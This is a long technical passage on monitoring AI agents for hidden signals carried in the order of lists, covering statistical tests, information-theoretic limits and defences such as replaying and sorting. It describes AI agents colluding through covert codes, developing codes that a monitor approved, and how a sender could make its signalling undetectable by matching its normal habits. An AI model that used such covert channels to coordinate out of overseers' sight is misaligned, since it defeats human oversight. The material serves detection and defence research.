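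False-discovery control is less strict because it limits the average share of alarms that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from m tests and compares the smallest with α/m, the second smallest with 2α/m, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and flags that test and all those before it.

Suppose the monitor tests 1,000 agents once each and accepts that 10% of its alarms may be false. The five smallest p-values are:

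| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00025 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00028 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.00035 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00110 | 0.0005 | No |

If all later p-values are also above their limits, the procedure flags four agents. It includes the second agent, even though that agent's p-value is above its limit, because the fourth agent's p-value is within its limit. A Bonferroni correction with a 10% chance of any false alarm would flag only the first agent.

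This procedure also needs many control episodes when signalling is rare. To flag one agent out of 1,000, it needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which takes 9,999 controls. With 999 controls, no p-value can be lower than 0.001, so the procedure can flag agents only if at least ten of them score higher than every control.

The monitor will often use the same controls for all its agents, which makes their p-values dependent. If the controls happen to be unusually regular, every agent looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate despite this dependence, provided scores have no ties. But the dependence invalidates Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values to test whether any agent is signalling. With three times as many tested agents as controls, and large numbers of both, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false-positive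 rate has a rate of 20.5%.

### Checking a growing log

Checking one agent repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. Gao gives the example of a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per check. Over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%. If the monitor instead retests a growing log after each of ten equal batches, the chance is lower because the tests share data, but it is still about 19% for a standard two-sided test.

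One solution is to calibrate the threshold on the highest score that each control episode reaches at any check. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this to predict whether an agent will fail its task. Its threshold limits false alarms over the whole run, so the monitor can check after every step. This also works for order signals if the control episodes last as long as the monitoring period.

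For a log with no planned end, the monitor can use e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. The monitor starts with 1 unit and bets everything it has on each new list. It then multiplies its winnings by the list's probability under the signal divided by the list's probability under the reference.

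For the buyer that uses alphabetical order half the time, each non-alphabetical list multiplies the winnings by 1.983, and each alphabetical list divides them by 60. If the buyer is innocent, the expected multiplier is 0.5 × 1.983 + 0.5 ÷ 60 = 1, so the game is fair. Under Ville's inequality, the winnings then have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the monitor checks.

Seven non-alphabetical lists in a row bring the winnings to about 121 and raise the alarm. If a buyer signals in every list and uses all orderings equally often, there is a 94% chance that its first seven lists are all non-alphabetical. The method also works well with many agents. To keep the combined chance of a false alarm at 1% for 1,000 buyers, the monitor raises the alarm when winnings reach 100,000 instead of 100, which takes 17 non-alphabetical lists in a row.

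The bet must specify what the signal looks like. For the Mallows buyer that signals in 10% of its lists, a bet on exactly that pattern gains 0.13 bits per list and takes at least 50 lists on average to grow from 1 unit to 100 units. If the pattern is unknown, the monitor can split its initial unit among several bets, such as bets on signals in 5%, 20% and 100% of lists, and add up the winnings. The combined bet is still fair, but it usually grows more slowly than the best single bet.

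A long innocent history delays detection. If the half-alphabetical buyer produces five alphabetical lists and five in other orders before it starts to signal, the monitor's winnings fall to about 0.00000004 units. The monitor then needs at least 32 more lists to reach 100 units. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software addresses this with a test that includes bets starting at later times. The monitor could similarly reserve part of its initial unit to start new bets each week.

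These guarantees depend on the reference distribution. If it gives an ordering too low a probability, the bets favour the monitor and may eventually produce a false alarm. The monitor can bet on conformal p-values instead, using a multiplier such as 0.5 ÷ √p. A p-value of 0.01 then multiplies the winnings by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves them. But this bet is fair only if earlier results don't make low p-values more likely, and reusing one fixed set of controls can break that condition. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that a drastic change in the data can leave the p-values looking perfectly normal, much as Kendall distance misses a switch between orderings at the same distance.

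### Updating the reference

After a change to an agent's prompt, tools or model, a detector that still uses an old reference will flag harmless orderings. A reference learned from current logs avoids this but may include a signal that was there from the start.

Suppose a buyer has signalled in 10% of its lists since its first day. The average distance in its own log is 1.75, and future batches will match it. A conformal threshold based on this log would flag the buyer in about 1% of batches, no more often than an innocent one. With a pooled reference, we can see that 1.75 is above the fleet's average of 1.39, but about 9% of innocent buyers would have a batch average at least that high.

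In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured the effect of a few abnormal cases in a shared control set. The table shows their average results on six sets of images with 3% contamination and a target false-positive rate of 1%.

| Control set | False-positive rate | Power, relative to the uncleaned set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncleaned | 0.5% | 1.0 |
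| Highest-scoring 3% deleted | 2.7% | 2.8 |
| 50 highest-scoring cases checked, abnormal ones removed | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| No contamination | 1.0% | 1.5 |

The abnormal cases in the control set had high scores, so they raised the threshold and hid other abnormal cases. Automatically deleting the highest scores also removed normal cases and raised the false-positive rate to nearly three times the intended level. Checking the 50 highest-scoring cases worked almost as well as having a clean set. Such checks would be harder with orderings, because a reviewer usually can't tell whether an unusual list contains a message. Contamination can also lower the threshold and cause more false alarms, because a signal that made lists more regular would add low scores to the controls.

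Updating the reference often can hide a gradual change. Suppose the monitor compares each week's 200 lists with those of the week before, and the share of lists with a signal rises by one percentage point a week. The average distance rises by only about 0.04 each week, well below the standard error of 0.12. After ten weeks the total rise is 0.36, which a comparison with the original reference has a good chance of detecting. The monitor should keep its old references and test new lists against both the original reference and the latest one.

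When the agent's model or prompt changes for a known reason, the monitor can build a new reference from fresh control episodes instead of live logs. Until it has enough episodes, it can compare each agent with similar agents that received the same update. If it uses 99 such agents as controls and flags an agent only when it scores higher than all of them, the false-positive rate is 1%. An update that affects all the agents equally won't cause extra alarms, but the comparison will be less likely to detect a signalling agent if several of the others are signalling too.

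## When can no test of the orderings alone succeed?

Even with a perfect reference distribution and a well-chosen threshold, a monitor can miss a signal that hardly changes how often the agent uses each ordering. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the size of that change, and Christian Cachin showed in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* that this divergence limits what any test can do. Steganography is the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking material, and most of the work that builds on Cachin's result concerns images.

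### Cachin's bound

Every test, however complicated, ends in either an alarm or no alarm. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, explains the limit with a theorem from information theory: processing data can't increase the divergence between two distributions. The divergence between a test's results for innocent and signalling agents therefore can't exceed the divergence between their logs. Written out, this is

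α × log₂(α ÷ (1 − β)) + (1 − α) × log₂((1 − α) ÷ β) ≤ D,

where α is the false-positive rate, β is the share of signals the test misses (so its power is 1 − β), and D is the divergence in bits, averaged over an innocent agent's logs.

If the divergence D is zero, the inequality holds only when the power equals the false-positive rate. A test that flags 1% of innocent agents then also flags 1% of signalling ones, which is no better than picking 1% of agents at random. A longer log doesn't help, because its divergence is also zero.

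The alphabetical buyer with a dispersion of 0.3 is a much easier case. If it starts to signal in every list and uses all 120 orderings equally often, the divergence is 6.91 − 4.28 = 2.63 bits per list. For a false-positive rate of 1% and a power of 90%, the left side of the inequality is 3.21 bits, so no test can achieve both with only one list.

Two independent lists have a divergence of 5.26 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out that two are enough. But the bound only shows which error rates are impossible, and doesn't guarantee that a test can achieve the others. The best possible test of two lists has a power of only about 78% at that false-positive rate. With three lists, the monitor can raise the alarm when they contain at least 11 reversed pairs in total, which flags 0.6% of innocent buyers and 90% of signalling ones.

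### Why a firm habit helps the monitor

When a sender uses all orderings equally often, the divergence per list is the maximum entropy minus the agent's normal entropy. The more regular the agent's normal orderings are, the more evidence each list provides.

| Innocent buyer's habit | Normal entropy (bits) | Divergence per list (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always alphabetical | 0 | 6.91 |
| Mallows model, dispersion 0.3 | 4.28 | 2.63 |
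| Shuffles evenly | 6.91 | 0 |

If the buyer always uses alphabetical order, the monitor can flag the first list that departs from it. It will never flag an innocent buyer, and it will miss a signalling buyer only when the message happens to produce alphabetical order, which occurs for one list in 120. This is the lowest miss rate possible under Cachin's bound, because with no false alarms the inequality reduces to β ≥ 2^(−D), and 2^(−6.91) is 1/120.

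An agent that orders at random leaves the most room for a signal. A buyer that normally picks every order with equal probability could send the full 6.9 bits with every list, and its orderings would have the same distribution as they would without a signal. Lískiewicz, Reischuk and Wölfel, in *Security Levels in Steganography*, call secure hiding "almost trivial" when normal behaviour is uniformly random. The monitor might still learn something from the partner's behaviour, but collecting more of the buyer's lists would not help.

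The divergence is also zero if a sender with a habit reproduces that habit exactly while it signals. The message can then carry no more than the entropy of the sender's normal orderings, which is 4.28 bits per list for the Mallows buyer and zero for the buyer that always lists items alphabetically. Recording the prompt can lower this limit, and lowers it to zero if the buyer follows the order of a list in its prompt.

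An exact match has to cover the whole log, including how one list follows another. If the buyer that rotates through five orderings in a fixed sequence instead picked one at random each time, the orderings would still be equally common, but the divergence would be 2.32 bits for each list after the first. In *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich show that there can be "catastrophic results" for secrecy when the sender doesn't know enough about past states.

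### Signals in only a few lists

When only a share q of lists carries a signal, both the change in each ordering's probability and the evidence from each list are smaller. Bloch (2015), in *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels*, proves an approximation for small q in a setting where a warden watches a noisy channel:

D ≈ q² × χ² ÷ (2 × ln 2) bits per list.

Here χ² measures how different the signal lists are from normal ones. It is the sum, over all orderings, of the squared difference between the ordering's probabilities in signal and normal lists, divided by its normal probability. The share q appears squared because a signal makes some orderings more common and others less common by the same total amount. To a first approximation, the evidence from these changes cancels out, leaving a much smaller remainder.

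Dividing q by ten should therefore reduce the divergence about 100-fold and require about 100 times as many lists. The table shows the minimum number of lists under Cachin's bound for a 1% false-positive rate and 90% power, with large figures rounded. The half-alphabetical buyer from earlier examples uses alphabetical order half the time.

| Lists with a signal | Mallows buyer, bits per list | Mallows buyer, fewest lists | Half-alphabetical buyer, bits per list | Half-alphabetical buyer, fewest lists |
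| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.63 | 2 | 2.46 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.059 | 55 | 0.0070 | 460 |
| 1% | 0.0024 | 1,300 | 0.00007 | 46,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.00006 | 50,000 | 0.0000007 | 4,600,000 |

The half-alphabetical buyer follows the rule almost exactly. For the Mallows buyer, going from 10% to 1% cuts the divergence only 24-fold, because some orderings are much more common in its signal lists than in normal ones. Reverse alphabetical order, for example, is about 5,150 times as likely in a signal list. The approximation becomes accurate only when signals are so rare that even these orderings are hardly more common than usual.

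*Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (Ligo, Moustakides and Veeravalli, 2015) analyses this difference for rare signals in random noise. If the signal observations look much like ordinary ones, the number needed grows as 1/q². If they stand out, it can grow at a rate closer to 1/q, but no more slowly than 1/q, because a log with no signal lists contains nothing to detect. When 1% of lists carry a signal, the monitor needs about 230 lists for a 90% chance of seeing at least one signal list.

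The choice of test matters more when signals are rare. For the Mallows buyer, the average-distance test needs about 200 lists when 10% carry a signal, less than four times the minimum of 55. At 1% it needs about 16,000, or 12 times the minimum. Averaging gives too little weight to the few conspicuous lists, so a monitor looking for rare signals should count highly unusual orderings instead. This too depends on good estimates of how often an innocent buyer produces such orderings.

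### The square-root law

The number of lists that can carry a signal undetected grows with the square root of the log's length. For the half-alphabetical buyer, the limit is 46 such lists in a log of 460 and 460 in a log of 46,000, so a log 100 times as long can hide only ten times as many.

Ker states this square-root law as a theorem about images. An image has n independent pixels, each either 0 or 1. A message of size m uses each pixel with probability m/n and changes the probability of a 1 in the pixels it uses. If m grows faster than √n, a detector can become arbitrarily accurate as n grows. If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector eventually does little better than guessing. When an agent keeps signalling in a fixed share of its lists, n is the number of lists, and the number that carry a signal grows in proportion to n, which is faster than √n. With a correct reference and enough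 comparable lists, the monitor will detect the signalling.

The theorem makes several assumptions that a monitor of AI agents can't take for granted:

- **Imperfect imitation:** The signal lists have a different distribution from normal ones. If the sender matches its habits exactly, the hidden message can grow in proportion to the log.
- **A known reference:** The monitor knows the normal distribution exactly.
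- **Independence:** Neither the normal choices nor the changes made by the signal depend on one another.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) relaxes the last assumption. Its proof allows each pixel to depend on the one before it, as an agent's list may depend on its previous list, but the changes must still be independent. In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, Ker (2010) weakens the assumption about the monitor's knowledge and finds a parallel to the law.

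*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking the law "with a pinch of salt", since the hidden message can grow as √n × log n in some models and in proportion to n in others. The practical support for the law comes from images, where Ker reports that detectors of the time performed as it predicts. A monitor of agents can use the same reasoning but has to calculate the actual numbers from its own agents' habits.

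### Orderings that a code never uses

A simple code can leave an exact trace even when an agent normally shuffles evenly. Five items have 120 orderings, which is enough to encode every six-bit message (2⁶ = 64 values) but not every seven-bit message (128 values). A code that assigns one ordering to each six-bit value uses 64 orderings and never uses the other 56.

*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) describes this gap for data stored in the order of a model's weights. A monitor of agents could apply the same idea if it knew the canonical order and how the code numbers the orderings. A list in one of the 56 unused orderings could not have come from this code. If a harmless buyer chose every ordering with equal probability, the chance that ten lists would all fall among the 64 used orderings is (64 ÷ 120)¹⁰, or about 0.002, so ten such lists would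 be strong evidence of the code.

The same ten lists would be weak evidence if the buyer tended to write its lists in alphabetical order. Suppose the code uses the first 64 orderings in dictionary order, which runs from A, B, C, D, E to E, D, C, B, A. These 64 include every list that starts with A or B. An innocent Mallows buyer with a dispersion of 0.3 would produce one of them 97% of the time, and all ten of its lists would be among them 77% of the time. The monitor therefore has to calculate this probability from the agent's own reference distribution.

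Over a longer log, the monitor can also count how many different orderings occur. In 200 lists, a buyer who shuffles evenly would use about 97 different orderings on average, while a buyer with one fixed six-bit code could use at most 64. The ten-list test, by contrast, fails when the canonical order is secret, because the monitor doesn't know which orderings the code leaves out.

### Do AI agents know their own ordering habits?

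The most pessimistic result, zero divergence, assumes that the sender knows its normal distribution exactly and can reproduce it. Filler and colleagues doubt that anyone will achieve this for digital media, because neither side fully knows how ordinary images are distributed. Their doubt doesn't carry over directly to orderings of five suppliers, which are far simpler because 119 numbers describe their distribution completely. Conditions such as the prompt and the previous list do make the distribution harder to know and reproduce.

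Language models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 model configurations on nine evaluations of behaviour such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Each model predicted how often it would behave that way in different situations. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when the model saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well, at 0.28. The three newest base models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at predicting themselves.

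The average measured behaviour of other models was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.53. That favours an outside monitor with good records over an agent relying on introspection. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but changed the behaviour it was predicting. But none of their evaluations measured orderings, and an agent could know its query order better than its response to pressure.

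Even if a model knows a distribution, it may not be able to follow it. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B sets of 100 simulated coin flips and asked whether each set came from a coin with a stated bias. The model usually rejected the wrong biases, but its own flips didn't accurately reproduce a bias it was asked for. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gemini models made 1,024 separate calls, and in each they had to choose one of four servers to inspect with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its least favoured server about 0.1% of the time instead of 25%. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* finds that the problem is worse when models produce each sample in a separate request than when they produce many in one answer. An agent that makes one list per run is closer to the separate-request case.

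A sender has to preserve the habits that an innocent agent follows without trying, while also choosing the order to encode a signal. These experiments suggest that an unaided model would do this badly. They are weaker evidence about agents with tools, because the strongest models can follow a distribution much better with an outside source of random numbers.

Some evidence also suggests that models implicitly recognise their own output. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) compared how models continue their own text with how they continue text from elsewhere. After post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the entropy of the models' next-word predictions was three to four times lower for their own text. A model may therefore have information about itself even if it describes itself poorly. But neither this study nor the others tested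 whether an agent can reproduce the frequencies of 120 orderings, which is a different task from recognising familiar text.

A sender's mistakes help the monitor only if it can measure them. Suppose a sender imitates the Mallows buyer but uses a dispersion of 0.35 instead of 0.3. The divergence is 0.029 bits per list, so by Cachin's bound any test needs at least 113 lists for a 1% false-positive rate and 90% power. The test of average distance needs about 310. Both figures are for a monitor that knows the buyer's normal distribution exactly. If the monitor has only 20 control lists, its estimate of the normal average has a standard error of 0.28, slightly more than the 0.26 difference between the sender's average and the normal one. Lískiewicz and colleagues make the general point that a method can be detectable by a monitor that knows the normal distribution but not by one that has to learn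 it from samples.

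## What can a monitor do when the orderings do not settle the matter?

If a sender reproduces its normal ordering exactly, no test of the orderings can reveal the signal. But the signal is useful only if it changes what the partner does, and the monitor may be able to observe that change. It can check whether the partner's actions follow the sender's order, or change the order and see whether the partner reacts. It can also stop the signal without detecting it, by sorting the lists before the partner reads them.

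### Does the partner's action follow the order?

Suppose a buyer normally shuffles its five suppliers evenly, then starts to signal using all 120 orderings equally often. Its partner bids in an auction whenever supplier A comes before supplier B, and otherwise stays out. The buyer's orderings look the same as before, but they now predict the bids. The monitor can measure this link with mutual information, which Ghanem's proposed detector also uses:

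I(order; action | task) = H(action | task) − H(action | task, order).

H is entropy, and "| task" means the monitor compares only rounds with the same task. The partner bids in half the rounds, so its action has an entropy of 1 bit. Anyone who knows the order and the rule can predict the action with certainty, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. If the partner ignored the order, the mutual information would be zero.

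The monitor doesn't need to know the rule in advance. Five suppliers make ten pairs, and each pair allows two simple rules, such as "bid if A comes before B" and "bid if B comes before A". If the bids are unrelated to the evenly shuffled lists, each of the 20 rules has a 1 in 2 chance of fitting any one round. The chance that at least one rule fits all 11 rounds is at most 20 ÷ 2¹¹, or about 1%.

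More complicated rules take much more data to detect. If no list occurs twice, each list is paired with only one action, so every action looks perfectly predictable even if it has nothing to do with the list. A permutation test that shuffles the actions among rounds with the same task shows how much mutual information this effect alone would produce. The monitor should also decide beforehand which actions to test and how soon after the list they must occur.

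Mutual information can be high even when the agents don't communicate, because something else may affect both of them. Suppose half of a company's orders are urgent. The buyer queries the fastest supplier first for 90% of urgent orders and 10% of routine ones. A separate shipping agent, which never sees the buyer's queries, books an express courier for the same percentages of urgent and routine orders. The buyer's first choice and the courier booking still have a mutual information of 0.32 bits.

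The false connection disappears if the monitor analyzes urgent and routine orders separately. But if the log mislabels 10% of the orders, 0.09 bits of it remain, no matter how many rounds the monitor collects.

An order can also influence another agent without carrying a message. Claude Haiku 4.5 prefers the first option, so it might favour whichever supplier came first in a buyer's list. The monitor would correctly find that the order affected the model's choice, but any copy of the model would react the same way.

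### Replaying the partner with a different message

The monitor can rule out a common cause by changing only the message in the partner's prompt. Denamganaï does this with the wording of messages, and compares the partner with an uninvolved copy of the same model.

The experiment used a simulated market in which three sellers and three buyers traded for ten hours. All six agents ran on DeepSeek v4-flash. Each hour, a seller could send one message to the other sellers, who read it at the start of the next hour. Two of the sellers, here called the speaker and the partner, took part in five kinds of market, with ten markets of each kind:

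- **No collusion:** the two sellers had no private agreement.
- **Joint reward:** their bonus depended on their combined profit, but the speaker's messages were neutral.
- **Stated intention:** they had a joint reward, and the speaker said openly what it would do with its price.
- **Code:** they had a joint reward and a secret rule. A message beginning with S told the partner to hold its price, and one beginning with L told it to lower it.
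- **Code and stated intention:** the speaker used the code and also stated an intention, which sometimes contradicted the code.

A script wrote the speaker's messages from short remarks, each of which had the same meaning in its S and L versions. Denamganaï then sampled 40 hours from each kind of market and replayed the partner's logged prompts, some with the speaker's original message and others with the message reworded by another model. The partner replied five times to each wording, and Denamganaï sorted the replies by whether the partner lowered, held, raised or withdrew its price.

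Each agent's score is the total variation distance between its replies to the original message and its replies to the reworded one, minus the distance between two sets of replies to the original. The subtraction allows for ordinary randomness in the replies. Suppose the partner holds its price in all five replies to the original message but in only one of five replies to the reworded one. The distance is 0.8. If a second set of replies to the original differs from the first by 0.2, the partner's score is 0.6.

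The uninvolved copy, or outsider, went through the same replays. It had the partner's role and the public history of the market, but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes. The final measure is the partner's score minus the outsider's. Denamganaï also asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to judge from the messages whether each market contained collusion.

| Market | Partner's score minus outsider's (95% interval) | Markets flagged from the speaker's messages | Markets flagged from all sellers' messages |
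| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, intention agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, intention contradicts | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

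The last two rows describe different hours of the same ten markets. The replay test clearly separated the markets with a code from those without one, but neither message-reading monitor did. Haiku found no collusion in any market when it read only the speaker's messages. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten innocent markets, because the other sellers talked openly about minimum prices.

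A score near zero would mean little if the outsider ignored all messages. To check this, Denamganaï replaced the speaker's message with others that had different meanings, in the markets with a stated intention. The outsider's replies changed by 0.05, with an interval that barely excluded zero (0.003 to 0.104). A second way of classifying the replies showed a clearer change of 0.14.

The test detects a private code carried by wording, so it missed the pair that colluded only through a joint reward. It would also miss a code carried by what the speaker chooses to say, because rewording preserves the meaning. Each replay changed only the latest message, so the test could also miss a code that depended on earlier messages. Denamganaï used one model and one market, told the partner what the code meant, and assumed that the colluders didn't know about the test.

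### Codes that agents develop themselves

Replays can also detect a code that nobody taught the agents. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave a sender a public report about a security incident and privately told it which of four connections was malicious. The sender had to summarise the report without revealing the connection. A receiver read the summary and chose a connection to block, and both agents then learned whether the choice was right. A monitor checked each summary but did not see the agents' history.

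After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents blocked the right connection 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The monitor approved every summary in the final test. When the researchers replaced a summary with one written for another connection, the receiver followed the replacement in all 160 decisions tested. Without its history, the receiver was right 26% of the time, so it had learned from their earlier exchanges how to read the sender's wording.

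A monitor should try an outsider without the public history as well as one with it. Denamganaï's outsider received that history, and if a pair had developed its code in public, the outsider might learn the code from it. The outsider and the receiver would then both react to the message, and the difference between their scores would be small.

Two copies of one model may even share a code before they have ever interacted. In another of Dineen and colleagues' experiments, Sol agents had to agree on which of 64 sentences stood for which of 64 values. The sentences differed only in a meaningless tag, such as "tqnzqvji". The pairs averaged 91% accuracy before any interaction, while guessing would give less than 2%. The researchers suggest alphabetical order as one possible basis for the agreement. Two agents could likewise share an order signal if each independently chose alphabetical order as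 the canonical order. An outsider built on the same model might then read the signal as well as the partner does.

Denamganaï proposes adding an outsider from another provider. If this increases the difference in scores, the partner and the first outsider probably shared a convention through their common model. The monitor should also check each score separately, because a difference of zero can mean that both agents reacted strongly or that neither did.

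### Reshuffling the list

Denamganaï and Dineen's group tested wording, so it is an inference that their method would also work on order. The monitor would replay the partner's prompt with the same suppliers in a different order, do the same with an outsider, and compare how much their actions changed. The changes should be similar if both merely favour the first supplier, and larger for the partner if only it can decode the order.

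Reordering an agent's lists and queries could be easier for a monitor than rewording its messages, because reordering a list leaves each item unchanged. Denamganaï needed a second check to confirm that the reworded messages had kept their meaning, and 9 of 160 failed it in the later markets. A monitor that reorders would still have to correct any later text that refers to "the first supplier", and keep the timestamps in sequence when it changes the order of the queries.

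The score depends on how the monitor reorders the list. A uniform shuffle leaves suppliers A and B in their original order half the time, so the partner that bids when A comes before B scores only 0.5, even if it always obeys the signal. Reversing the list swaps every pair and gives a score of 1. But reversal would not reveal a code based on which supplier comes third, because the third of five items stays third. A monitor that doesn't know the code should therefore use both reversals and shuffles.

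*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a related test. The researchers trained one model to describe a language model's internal state in words, and a second model to reconstruct that state from the description. They checked for hidden messages by rewording the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. Each change made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the order of the bullet points carried little information that the second model needed. The test measured reconstruction rather than an agent's actions, and it did not compare the second model with an uninvolved reader.

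A monitor can combine replays with other evidence. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) describes a detector that looks for unusual internal states and measures how much one agent's communication changes the probabilities of another's actions. In simulated auctions, a colluding case scored higher than an innocent one 99.3% of the time when all agents used the same model, and 85.4% of the time when they used different models. These figures are for the combined detector, so they don't show how well the influence measure works alone.

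### What can an informed reader extract?

The partner may not act on a signal straight away, or its normal task may give it no chance to. The monitor can instead ask it a question that the hidden message would help to answer. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare a receiver that may know the code with a sentinel, a trusted model that doesn't. Their steganographic gap is

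gap = (receiver's score with the message − its score without it) − (sentinel's score with the message − its score without it).

Suppose the monitor asks which of two companies will win an auction. Seeing the buyer's list raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90%, and the sentinel's from 50% to 55%. The gap between their gains is 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points. Dividing this by the receiver's 40-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.875, so the sentinel missed seven-eighths of the receiver's gain.

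Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that tracked a series of coin flips. They trained one model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another to use "East" and "West" as well. The normalised gap depended on how many of the codewords the sentinel could decode.

| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Normalised gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sun, Moon, East, West | None | 0.92 |
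| Sun, Moon, East, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |
| Sun, Moon | None | 0.70 |

The measure needs no reference distribution, so it could detect an order signal even if the sender imitated its own habits perfectly. But it can miss a signal if the monitor asks the wrong question. In one test, a cipher scrambled words but left numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the monitor asked for the answer to a maths problem, and large when it asked whether the text mentioned being evaluated.

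The gap can also be misleading if the sentinel is less capable than the receiver, or if the receiver deliberately answers badly. Trying several sentinels helps with the first problem. A positive gap shows only that the receiver can use the hidden information when asked, whereas Denamganaï's test measures whether the partner's behaviour changes in its own task.

Neither test reveals much about a code that the partner hasn't learned yet. When Dineen's group decoded messages from the fourth round using a key built from the end of the game, they did 9.7 percentage points better than the receiver had at the time. A monitor that finds nothing early should keep the logs and test again later.

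### Sorting the lists before the partner sees them

A monitor that controls the connection between two agents can put every list in alphabetical order before passing it on. For a five-item list, the receiving agent then sees the same order whichever of the 120 possible orders the sender chose, so the order carries zero bits. Sorting removes the signal even when no test could detect it. It doesn't reveal whether the original order carried a signal, so the monitor should keep that order in its own log.

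Rewording messages is a less complete defence than sorting, which removes all differences in order. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, proposed having a trusted, less capable model paraphrase a model's output before other copies read it. When Dineen's group added a paraphraser to pairs of agents that already had a code, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. But three new pairs that had a paraphraser from the start still learned to communicate, with accuracy of 75% to 87.5%. A paraphrase can preserve some differences between messages, and agents can learn to use them.

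Random reshuffling also removes the signal, provided the sender can't influence the shuffle. Wood and Stringer show that randomly reordering a model's weights destroyed data hidden in their order, with little effect on the model's performance. For lists, reshuffling has an advantage over sorting if the partner tends to favour the first item, because alphabetical order would benefit supplier A every time, while random order would spread the benefit evenly.

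Both methods leave the agent other choices that can carry a signal. If the buyer can choose any five of eight approved suppliers, its choice among the 56 possible sets can carry 5.8 bits even after the list is sorted. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) describes a protocol that puts the fields and tool calls in each message into a fixed order and rejects messages that break its other rules. Tailor notes that an agent with M acceptable plans can still send up to log₂ M bits by choosing among them.

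In tests of the whole protocol with small open models, a decoding program tried to recover the hidden information. It beat the best blind guess by 35 percentage points in planning and negotiation tasks, but by only 2 points in summarisation, which left fewer choices open.

The monitor should check that its sorting works, since the partner might still see the original order in timestamps or a shared log. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) recommends sending known test messages through a defence, decoding whatever survives, and reporting the mutual information between the sent and decoded messages, with the Miller–Madow correction for small samples. If sorting has removed the order signal, this figure should be close to zero.

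### When changing the order does harm

Sorting a list alphabetically is harmless when its order means nothing to an honest reader, as with approved suppliers or meeting attendees. It would damage search results ranked by relevance, repairs ranked by urgency, or events listed in the order they happened. It would also ruin instructions whose steps must be followed in order, such as switching off the power before opening a machine.

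When some steps must come before others, the monitor can still put the actions in a fixed order by always choosing the alphabetically first action whose prerequisites are complete. In the cloud-computing task with three permitted orderings, this rule always produces the same one, so the agent's choice of order can no longer carry 1.6 bits, and the task still works.

Sorting actions is harder than sorting a finished list, because the monitor has to hold the actions back until it has them all. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for AI agents that collects outgoing requests and releases them in fixed time windows. It still lists the choice among legitimate orderings as a way to send information, and recommends fixed templates for sensitive outputs. For the buyer, waiting might delay the first quotes by a few seconds. But if the buyer uses each quote to decide whom to ask next, or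 stops once it has a good price, it can't supply all five queries in advance.

The monitor has to compromise on rankings, because the partner needs the order. It could split a ranking of ten suppliers into the top three and the other seven, and list each group alphabetically. This reduces the most information the ranking can carry from 21.8 bits to 6.9. The partner would still learn which three suppliers the buyer recommends, but not which of them it thinks is best.
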